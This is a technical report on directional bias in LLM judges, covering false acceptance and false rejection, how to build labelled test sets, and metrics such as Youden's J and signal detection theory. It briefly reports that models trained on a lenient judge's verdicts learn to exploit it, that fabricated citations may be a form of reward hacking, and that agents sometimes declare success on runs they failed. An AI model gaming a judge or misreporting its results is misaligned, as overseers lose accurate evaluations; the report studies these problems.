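# Directional bias in LLM judges: accepting weak outputs, rejecting sound ones, and how this changes between model versions

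## What an LLM judge decides and the two ways it can be wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model used to give a verdict or score on an output, usually one that another model wrote. The output may be a one-line answer to a trivia question, a program, a customer-service conversation or the full record of an agent operating a computer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The judge is normally a general-purpose model whose weights stay fixed, and a prompt specifies what it should look for.

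The judge may look at one output at a time (pointwise judging) or compare several, with or without a reference answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists both choices among the inputs to any such evaluation. Leniency and strictness, as defined below, apply only to pointwise judging. A judge that only picks the better of two answers can pick wrongly, but it can't be lenient or strict because it never accepts or rejects an answer.

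People use these judges mainly because human review is slow. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the programming feedback written by five models. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed roughly 800 hours to label about a thousand agent runs.

### Where the verdicts go

The most familiar use of an LLM judge is benchmark grading. A factual benchmark such as SimpleQA provides a question and a target answer, and the judge decides whether a model's free-text reply matches the target. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o for this grading, then used the same judge and grading template to train a model. A reply received a reward of 1 if the judge marked it correct and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that a weaker judge may mark long but wrong replies as correct, and that the model in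 training then learns to exploit the error.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how each kind of error affects a model in training. They trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. One judge, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers. A model trained on its verdicts gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, against 11 for the same model trained with the answer key. Yue and Vance then made the judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of answers. After training with the stricter judge, the model declined to name 98% of the capitals it had previously known for former states such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia.

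Judges also decide which data to keep. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and dropped every pair that scored below 10. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, and it cut one dataset from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. It wrongly kept the other 29% or so of the ill-formed pairs, and the 71% figure doesn't measure how many good pairs it wrongly removed.

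An LLM judge can help decide whether a new version ships. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a release gate for software used in fraud and money-laundering investigations. A panel of LLM judges scores the outputs against a rubric written by investigators, and the scores inform the decision to promote a change or roll it back. The judge has a smaller role in Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), where fixed thresholds on five measures, including success rate and response time, determine whether each build ships, and the LLM judge serves as a cross-check. On 60 cases, the judge and the gate agreed only slightly more often than chance. Maiorano attributes the disagreements to slow responses and misrouted requests, which are not visible in the text the judge reads.

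In a live product, the judge's job is to flag faults. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. Anyone testing a judge therefore has to decide first whether to count what the model writes or what the surrounding system does with it as the verdict.

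### False acceptance and false rejection

A verdict is wrong only by comparison with something. The reference label is the verdict that testers treat as correct. It may come from people, from running the code, or from construction, as when a researcher plants a bug and so knows that it is there. An output is *sound* if its reference label says that the judge should accept it and *defective* if the label says that the judge should reject it. "Defective" covers irrelevant and incomplete outputs as well as false ones. Verdict and label together give four outcomes:

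| | Output is sound | Output is defective |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

Each error has its own rate:

- False acceptance rate (FAR) = false acceptances ÷ all defective outputs
- False rejection rate (FRR) = false rejections ÷ all sound outputs

Each rate uses a single column of the table, so adding sound outputs to a test set does not change the FAR. The FAR also differs from the share of accepted outputs that are defective. If a judge accepts all 90 sound outputs and 5 of the 10 defective ones in a test set, its FAR is 50%, but only 5 of the 95 outputs it accepts are defective.

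Some replies contain no usable verdict, and papers treat them differently. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) leaves them out of both rates, while *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) counts them as wrong when computing accuracy. This choice can affect the reported results because such replies can be common. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 9.7% of the judges' outputs lacked a usable label.

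A judge is *lenient* if it leans toward false acceptance and *strict* if it leans toward false rejection. *Directional bias* is a systematic tendency toward either error. Mahmud, whose judges review hardware designs written as code, writes that a lenient reviewer lets defects continue toward the finished chip, while a strict one raises so many false alarms that engineers stop reading its warnings.

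A judge's directional bias is separate from how much it knows. With its threshold tightened to 0.98, Yue and Vance's judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct. A threshold below 0.96 would have reversed the verdict without changing what the judge knew. This is why signal detection theory measures discrimination (d′) separately from the criterion (c), which is where the judge sets its threshold. A judge can also make many errors in both directions. In Mahmud's tests, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 26% of buggy modules and rejected 41% of correct ones.

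Directional bias differs from random error, which makes a judge's verdicts on the same item vary in both directions. Mahmud drew five verdicts per item from each of three models, and all five agreed on 93–94% of items, so taking a majority vote did not help. Directional bias also differs from position preference, where the verdict depends on which of two answers comes first, and from length preference, where padding an answer changes its rating. Both preferences are weaker in stronger judges but have not disappeared. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest model tested and 12–15% for several stronger ones.

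### Why "false positive" is ambiguous

Many papers call the two errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they differ on which class is positive. Mahmud uses judges to find bugs, so buggy code is the positive class and a false positive is a sound module that the judge rejected. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) likewise treats hallucinated outputs as positives. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) studies much the same task as Mahmud, but on ordinary software and with the opposite labels, so a rejected sound program is a false negative.

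Studies of answer grading tend to use the same convention as Jin and Chen. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) use "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the judge accepted, as does *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026). Zhang and colleagues use both conventions in one paragraph. They call a missed defect a false negative, but when they cite Jain and colleagues on the same failing, they call it a low true-negative rate.

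The choice of positive class changes some of the numbers as well as the names. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a safety policy. One judge caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 safe responses. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.45 if "violating" is the positive class and 0.91 if "safe" is. Its FAR is 24% and its FRR is 14.5% either way.

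The sections below speak only of false acceptance and false rejection, whatever words a source uses. For reading the sources themselves, the terms translate as follows:

| | If "defective" is positive | If "sound" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | false negative | false positive |
| False rejection | false positive | false negative |
| FAR | 1 − recall | 1 − specificity |
| FRR | 1 − specificity | 1 − recall |

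Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the judge labels positive. Specificity is the share of negatives that it labels negative.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are sound. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 90%, with an FAR of 100% and an FRR of zero. A judge that rejects all 10 defective outputs and, by mistake, 10 sound ones has the same accuracy, with an FAR of zero and an FRR of 11%. The first judge is useless as a filter, but the second may be a very good one.

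The general relation, with *b* for the base rate (the share of sound outputs among those the judge sees), is:

accuracy = 1 − *b* × FRR − (1 − *b*) × FAR

When *b* is 0.9, a one-percentage-point rise in the false rejection rate (FRR) lowers accuracy nine times as much as the same rise in the false acceptance rate. Choosing a judge by its accuracy on such a set therefore mostly selects for a low FRR.

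Jain and colleagues found this problem in real data. They had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, and one that accepted all the feedback would be about 92.5% accurate.

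Stronger judges with similar accuracy can also differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten models to check 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer provided, and varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning. Average accuracy was 96.5% and barely changed, but the share of errors that were false acceptances fell by 28.9 percentage points when the prompt became more detailed, and switching models shifted it by as much as 56.1 points. At that accuracy, a typical judge makes only about 21 errors in 600, so a few verdicts can change the share substantially. For most items, the reference label was the verdict on which at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, which probably inflates the accuracy figure.

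A judge's directional bias also skews any score computed from its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything and therefore scores every model at 100%, regardless of quality.

### From agreement to direction

Early tests of LLM judges mostly measured how often they agreed with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff credit a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues with showing that a strong judge could match human agreement on open-ended chat. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) showed how much that measure could miss, even on a deliberately easy task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges (eleven language models and two string-matching rules) marked the answers against reference answers. Individual human markers agreed with the human majority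 98.5% of the time, so ambiguity in the task could explain little of the judges' disagreement with people.

A judge that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance, separated the judges better. When it exceeded 0.8, the judge's scores were within about 5 points of the human ones.

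Thakur and colleagues also estimated which way each judge leaned. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P_+. In this report's terms, the FAR is then (1 − P_c) × P_+ and the FRR is (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+). A judge is lenient if its P_+ is above one half, and most judges were well above that. The estimates imply an FAR of about 34% and an FRR below 1% for Llama-2 70B, and about 9% and 4% for GPT-4 Turbo. JudgeLM-7B, a model built for judging, was the exception, with an FAR of roughly 6% and an FRR of roughly 26%.

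The judges were most lenient on answers that were nearly right. For example, a model asked to name five Tudor monarchs might answer "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" and leave out the numerals that identify which ones it means. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of such under-specified answers, compared with 98% of answers that named a wrong person or thing. Some weaker judges accepted the single word "Sure" as a correct answer.

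The judges closest to human opinion made more false rejections than false acceptances, which seems to point the other way. But these are counts, and they depend on the base rate, the share of answers that are right. At GPT-4 Turbo's implied error rates, false rejections outnumber false acceptances once more than about 69% of answers are right. For Llama-3 70B, that share would have to exceed 90%, so the base rate may not fully explain the result.

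Later work found bias in both directions. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on records of computer-using agents and found a shared leniency toward runs in which the agent declared success but had failed. Four months later, Mahmud reported that eleven of twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of buggy hardware modules, while several rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

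## Building a test set that can reveal the direction of error

The lenient judges in Sun and colleagues' tests and the strict ones in Mahmud's graded different items, labelled to different standards. To find out which way a particular judge leans, a tester needs labelled items that can expose errors in both directions. The tester collects enough sound and defective outputs, sorts the defective ones by kind, pairs each of them with a sound output for the same task, and settles disputed labels before counting them against the judge.

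### Collecting enough of both

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates each error rate from a separate class of items, so the number of items in each class matters more than the total.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, had this problem with a judge that searches the web to decide whether a citation is real or fabricated. In a first check on 50 hand-labelled citations, the judging pipeline was right on 96%. But only six of the 50 were fabricated, so labelling every citation real would have scored 88%, and the four-citation difference could easily be chance (p = 0.125). Even a judge that caught all six could have an FAR as high as 46%, the upper end of the 95% interval.

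Naboulsi then drew 150 citations in a way that brought in more fabricated ones, 73 in all, and this set showed a pattern that the first could not have. The pipeline missed about 22% of the fabricated citations, but the judge's own mistakes were mostly in the other direction. Of the 60 sampled citations that it had called fabricated, 12 were not. It was wrong on only 2 of the 45 that it had called real after a simpler automatic checker had failed to confirm them.

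A random sample of real traffic rarely contains enough defective outputs. At the 7.5% defect rate in Jain and colleagues' data, a tester would need roughly 1,330 random items to get 100 defective ones. It takes less work to seek out defective items until there are about as many of them as sound ones. This leaves both error rates unchanged as long as the added items resemble the defective outputs the judge will be given in use. It does change overall accuracy, so Naboulsi weighted the sampled citations back to their original mix before reporting accuracy.

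The arithmetic for sample size is short. Suppose that a judge accepts 10 of 100 defective items. The estimated FAR is 10%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If it accepts 40 of 400, the estimate is the same but the interval shrinks to between 7.2% and 13.4%. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, a good approximation to the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

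For an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is ±5.9 percentage points with 100 items and ±2.9 with 400, because halving the margin takes four times as many items. A hundred weak outputs and a hundred sound ones are plenty to tell a false acceptance rate of 10% from a false rejection rate of 40%. If the rates are 10% and 15%, even 400 outputs of each kind will only just separate them.

Calling the judge several times on each item is not a substitute for testing more items. If the judge is called five times on each of 100 defective items and accepts the same 10 every time, it has accepted 50 of 500. Treating the 500 verdicts as separate items in the formula would give an interval of about 7.5% to 13%, although the tester has learned nothing new about other items. Mahmud's repeated verdicts were nearly always unanimous, which comes close to this case. Repeated calls are useful for a different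 purpose, measuring how much the judge's verdicts vary on the same input.

New items can also overlap in what they test, so adding questions helps more than adding answers to the same questions. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short answers to 15 science questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against its question's ten-point checklist. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If the roughly 800 absent points were independent, the FAR would be between roughly 8% and 13%. But 46 of the 85 errors came from 3 of the 13 questions that remained. Zhu therefore resampled whole questions, which widened the interval to 5.5–15.5%, about what 140 independent items would give.

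### Sorting defective items by kind

A judge's FAR is an average over the defective items in the set, so the choice of items can change it a lot. The table illustrates four kinds of defective item worth labelling separately, using one of Zhu's questions, how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior.

| Kind | Example | One way to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | An explanation of how a microwave oven works | Take the answer to another question |
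| On-topic but not answering | A history of the household refrigerator | Take a highly ranked but irrelevant search result |
| Incomplete | An account that leaves out the compressor | Remove a required point from a sound answer |
| Fluent but wrong | A claim that evaporation releases heat into the interior | Collect real mistakes, or alter one claim |

The difference between the first two kinds shows up in search. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) gave three models Wikipedia articles that human assessors had marked irrelevant to a query, and asked whether they were relevant. On the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1-mini accepted 22% of the articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100, but 12% of those ranked between 700 and 800. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 70% and 52%. A test set padded with obviously irrelevant articles would have made both judges look less lenient than they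 are on highly ranked ones.

Relevance also comes in degrees. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used passages that people had graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The judges often raised irrelevant passages to a middle grade but rarely to the top one. These collections conventionally count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant, so raising a passage from 1 to 2 is a false acceptance, but raising it from 0 to 1 is not. Keeping the human grades lets a tester see how far below the threshold the accepted items were.

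A judge can be strict overall and still lenient toward one kind of weak answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge grading answers about Korean statutes tended to reject answers that people accepted. Yet it often passed generic answers that human graders had marked down for leaving out a required detail, such as the ministry responsible. To label such answers consistently, people need a list of what a complete answer must contain.

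Fluent errors also differ from one another. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 clean engineering solutions. Sixty had a wrong digit, and the other 60 misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any number. None of the four judges marked more than about a third of the misstatements as errors.

Reporting a separate rate for each kind of defect requires more items. If 100 defective items are split evenly among four kinds and the judge accepts 5 of the 25 in one of them, the interval for that kind runs from 7% to 41%. If the rate for each kind matters, each kind needs about 100 items.

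### Pairing each defective item with a sound sibling

Defective outputs often differ from sound ones in ways unrelated to the defect. They may be longer or come from harder tasks. To limit these differences, a test set can pair each defective output with a sound sibling, a correct output for the same task that is as similar as possible in length and style. Mahmud's benchmark has 114 such pairs of hardware modules, with one specification per pair. Mahmud also removed file names and telltale comments, and dropped eight candidate items because the specification or a comment revealed the answer.

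The judge should see only one version from each pair at a time, because a choice between two can't show whether the judge is lenient or strict, and a reviewer in real use has no correct version to compare against. The two verdicts are then scored together. *EngTrace* counted a defect as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and passed the original version of that step, so a judge that flags everything gets no credit.

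Sometimes one sibling is not enough. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. Each faulty answer had three correct counterparts:

- an answer that cites the newer standard;
- the same answer as the faulty one, but to a question about a date before the replacement;
- an answer that cites an older standard which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

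A judge that objects to every old document will catch all the faults but fail the second counterpart. One open model with 32 billion parameters did almost exactly this in a pilot. The third counterpart exposes a judge that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists, but it was only a partial control. After the runs, Shah and colleagues found that replacements shared far more of their abstract with the older document than updates did, so a judge could have told the two apart by resemblance alone.

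Yu and colleagues separated answering from keyword matching by adding one sentence to irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence answered the question without using its words, and another used its words without answering it. A judge should now pass the first passage and still fail the second.

Artificial defects like these may be easier to spot than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs, using twelve judges, which gave 504 judgments of each kind. The judges missed 28 real faults, which came from code written by language models, but only 9 faults made by changing a single operator or value. They rejected the correct versions at nearly the same rate (22% and 21%). With only 42 designs, the evidence is weaker than the 504 judgments suggest, but ten of the twelve judges missed more of the real faults. Mahmud suggests that this is because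 an artificial fault changes one visible token, while a real one sits in code that was generated to look right. The misstated rules in *EngTrace* show that a planted defect can also be hard to catch when it leaves no such visible change. A set built mainly from planted defects should still include some real ones, to check that the FAR is similar on both.

### Where reference labels come from

The measured direction of a judge's error depends on the reference labels. Suppose 100 outputs are sound, 100 are defective, and a judge gets every one right. If lenient human labellers pass 20 of the defective outputs, the reference labels 120 outputs as sound, and the judge rejects 20 of them. Its measured FRR is 17% and its FAR is zero, so the judge looks strict even though it made no errors.

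Strict labels have the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues' labellers failed any run in which the agent gave an answer it had not obtained or verified on the computer, even if the answer was correct. A judge that passes such a run makes a false acceptance, but its verdict would be right if only the answer counted. The judges' prompt contained the same rule, but part of their measured leniency may still depend on it.

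People can label almost any kind of output, but they make mistakes and apply different standards. Sun and colleagues had three people label each run independently, and two senior reviewers discussed every run on which the three disagreed. Naboulsi's labels all came from one person, so there is no way to measure how much they depend on that person. In a small audit for *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), the human was more liberal than the judge in six of eight disagreements. This is weak evidence that the judge is strict, because eight fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's error rates when the labellers' own error rates are known. The correction assumes that the judge and labeller err independently given the true answer, which is doubtful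 if both find the same items hard.

**Executed tests** give consistent labels, but they can fail sound work or pass defective work. In six of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the supposedly faulty module did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or start-up. These six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent missed faults, and removing them cuts the pooled FAR from 8.2% to 4.3%. Before the audit, most judges also seemed to miss 30–50% of one code generator's faults, but all of those apparent misses came from three of the six pairs. Defective work that passes is harder to find, because the defect may appear only on inputs the test doesn't try. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' automatic checks on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, and either the judge or the check could be wrong.

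**Construction** labels outputs without anyone having to judge them, but the labels cover only the error the researcher planted. Selvam and Ghosh (*Eval-Pair Matrix*, 2026) rewrote source passages to support a false claim, had models answer questions from the altered passages, and asked judges to check the answers against the originals. They labeled an answer defective if it repeated the false claim and sound otherwise. A human reviewer examined 25 cases in which a judge had flagged a "sound" answer and found no genuine false alarms: 22 answers contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. Relying on the original labels would have made the judges look too strict.

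The planting itself also needs checking. Selvam and Ghosh required that:

- the altered claim is of the same type as the original and still reads grammatically;
- it changes the correct answer to the question;
- all the rewritten passages agree with it;
- no trace of the original claim remains in them;
- the original passages contradict it.

Of 300 altered records, 25 failed at least one of these checks. Zhu's method avoids unplanned errors by fixing which checklist points each answer contains, but it repeats the same sentences across answers. Zhu notes that this repetition makes the task closer to spotting a sentence than to judging facts.

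### Settling disputed labels

When a judge and a label disagree, the judge may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the instructions may allow both verdicts. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends improving the judge in the first case, correcting the labeller in the second, and rewriting the guideline in the third. Tests that plant defects need another category, which Selvam and Ghosh use, for cases where the judge finds a real error other than the planted one.

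Some label errors come from data processing rather than judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that turned reviewers' comments on contracts into labels and marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses therefore lost marks for a false alarm. Comparing a few dozen labels with the original comments would probably reveal a fault like this.

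Reviewing only the disagreements biases the result in the judge's favour, because a corrected label can remove an error from the judge's record but cannot add one. Selvam and Ghosh also reviewed cases in which judge and label agreed. All 31 acceptances they checked were correct, but 2 of the 23 rejections were not. Mahmud chose modules to inspect by how narrowly they had failed their tests, which does not depend on any judge's verdict. Hiding the judge's verdict from the reviewer also helps, as when Naboulsi labelled the second set without seeing the pipeline's evidence.

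Other models can suggest which labels to check, but they should not decide whether those labels are correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. An automated verifier examined roughly 1,000 flagged questions and found the key wrong in 24% and right in 65%. Models also miss many bad labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) looked at pairs of nearly identical sentences, one meant to be grammatical and the other not. Panels of models found only 9–20% of the pairs whose labels native speakers did not support, while a single human judge found 47%.

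Correcting a label changes the measured FAR and FRR, so the labels need version numbers as well as the judge. An anchor set used to compare judge versions should keep the same labels throughout a comparison. If a label has to change, the tester should rescore every version's verdicts against the new one.

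## Measuring which way a judge leans

Several measures of which way a judge leans use four counts from a labelled set: the sound outputs it accepts and rejects, and the defective outputs it accepts and rejects. Suppose two judges score the same 100 sound and 100 defective outputs. Judge A accepts 95 sound outputs and 30 defective ones, while Judge B accepts 70 sound outputs and 5 defective ones. Each makes 35 errors, so both are 82.5% accurate, but A accepts six times as many defective outputs as B.

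Real models can differ in the same way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a request calls for a tool, meaning an outside function the model can run. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were right 65% and 64% of the time, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases.

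### Error rates and their summaries

Judge A has a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 30% and a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 21% to 40% for the FAR and 1.6% to 11.3% for the FRR, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Judge B has an FAR of 5% and an FRR of 30%.

One rate alone is weak evidence of which way a judge leans. If a judge's FRR falls, it may have become better at telling outputs apart, or it may simply accept more of everything. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, were mainly interested in how often models that check worked solutions to maths problems flag correct ones. They also ran every condition on faulty solutions, because they consider both rates the minimum for interpreting any change. Sun and colleagues plot the share of successful runs accepted on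 one axis and the share of failed runs rejected on the other, and lenient and strict judges form separate clusters.

Two common summaries combine the rates into one number:

- Youden's J = 1 − FAR − FRR
- balanced accuracy = 1 − (FAR + FRR) ÷ 2 = (J + 1) ÷ 2

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Judges A and B both have a J of 0.65 and a balanced accuracy of 82.5%.

Collot and colleagues recommend these summaries for choosing a judge that will compare models. If a share *x* of a model's outputs is sound, its pass rate under the judge is (1 − FRR) × *x* + FAR × (1 − *x*). The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by J. With either A or B, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.5 points.

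Collot and colleagues' safety-policy example has a second judge, with an FAR of 43% and an FRR of 7.5%, against 24% and 14.5% for the first. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but a lower J (0.49 against 0.61). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

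Neither summary shows which way a judge leans, because swapping the FAR and the FRR leaves both summaries unchanged. The simplest measure of direction is FAR − FRR, which is +25 percentage points for A and −25 for B.

Another option is the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call "leniency". It is 30 ÷ 35, or 86%, for judge A and 14% for judge B. The share doesn't measure how many errors a judge makes, so a judge that made six false acceptances and one false rejection on the same 200 outputs would also score 86%. The share also depends on the base rate.

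### Graded scores

Many judges give a grade instead of a verdict. A tester can choose a cut-off, treat grades above it as acceptances and calculate the FAR and FRR as usual, but this discards every error that doesn't cross the cut-off. Three measures keep those errors:

- mean signed difference = the average of (judge's grade − human grade)
- share overrated = outputs that the judge graded higher than people did ÷ all outputs
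- share underrated = outputs that the judge graded lower than people did ÷ all outputs

A positive mean signed difference indicates leniency. In Zhu's test, the judge credited answers with an average of 0.46 more checklist points than they contained, out of ten. The mean can hide errors that cancel out. If a judge scores half of the outputs one grade too high and the rest one grade too low, its mean signed difference is zero.

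The two shares reveal that problem, but not the size of the errors. On the 2020 collection of search passages that Yu and colleagues used, Mistral-7B overrated 55% of passages and Llama-3.2-3B overrated 51%. Yet Llama's mean signed difference was slightly larger (+0.69 against +0.65 on a 0-to-3 scale), which suggests that its overratings were bigger.

The ends of a scale can make a judge look biased when it is only inaccurate. For example, no judge can underrate a passage that people graded 0. A judge that picked grades from 0 to 3 at random would average 1.5, so on passages with an average human grade of 0.5, its mean signed difference would be +1. Calculating the difference separately for each human grade reveals the problem, because the random judge would average 1.5 too high on passages graded 0 and 1.5 too low on those graded 3.

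*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates strictness with a statistical model instead. Seventeen open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, which in its usual form says that:

log-odds of a grade over the one below it = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the dimension − height of the step between the two grades

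The severity term measures how strict a rater is after allowing for the quality of the summaries it rated. It only compares raters with one another, so if all the models are lenient, the severity terms won't show it unless people are among the raters.

Statistics that need no reference labels can't show direction either. Zhu calculated one called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 on the lenient judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct labels. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

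### Signal detection theory

The difference between FAR and FRR depends on both a judge's threshold for accepting an output and its ability to tell sound outputs from weak ones. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Someone who reports hearing nearly every faint tone may have excellent hearing or may just be quick to say "yes."

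In signal detection theory, a judge accepts an output if the evidence that it is sound exceeds a fixed bar. Sound outputs produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so the evidence for sound and defective outputs forms two overlapping bell curves. A defective output above the bar is a false acceptance, and a sound one below it is a false rejection. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the bar from the midpoint between the peaks. If the bar is below the midpoint, c is negative and the judge is lenient.

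Both numbers can be calculated from the two error rates. Let H be the share of sound outputs that the judge accepts (1 − FRR) and F be the FAR. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.95) is 1.645, because 95% of the curve lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. In the same way, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.30) is −0.524. The formulas are:

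d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

For the two judges, they give:

- Judge A: d′ = 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17, and c = −½ × (1.645 − 0.524) = −0.56
- Judge B: d′ = 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17, and c = −½ × (0.524 − 1.645) = +0.56

According to the theory, A and B are equally able to tell sound outputs from defective ones and differ only in how good an output must seem before they accept it.

The sign of c adds nothing to the two rates, because c is negative exactly when the FAR exceeds the FRR. Its size is more informative, because the gap between the rates also depends on d′. If judge A's d′ rose to 3 while its c stayed at −0.56, its FAR would fall to 17% and its FRR to 2%. The gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 15, even though the bar had not moved relative to the midpoint. Balanced accuracy also depends on both d′ and c. With a d′ of 2.17, it is 82.5% for judge A but would be 86%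 with the bar at the midpoint.

**Sign of c.** Papers differ on whether accepting or rejecting counts as the response. The choice reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) writes its formulas with rejection rates but counts acceptance as the response, so a lower c still means that the judge accepts more readily. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count rejection as the response, so a more negative c means a stricter judge. Under that convention, Judge A's c would be +0.56. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also count flagging an error as the response. Their "FAR" (false-alarm rate) is the share of correct solutions that a model flags, which is called FRR here.

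z is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1, as when a judge accepts all 100 sound outputs. Chen and colleagues apply the usual remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total before dividing. H becomes 100.5 ÷ 101, and z(H) is 2.58. If the judge accepted all of 1,000 sound outputs, z(H) would be 3.29, so a very high d′ partly reflects the size of the test set. The correction changes judge A's figures only slightly, to a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.54.

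**Intervals.** The standard error of c is approximately ½ × √(v(H) + v(F)), where v(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × φ²), *n* is the number of outputs behind the rate and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z(*p*). For judge A, the 95% interval for c runs from −0.80 to −0.32. The standard error of d′ is twice as large, and its interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.7. Tests therefore detect a shift in c more easily than a change of the same size in d′. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found a reliable shift in c in 13 of 15 comparisons and a reliable change in d′ in none, but they don't conclude that d′ stayed the same, because changes in it are harder to detect.

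### Whether the theory fits language models

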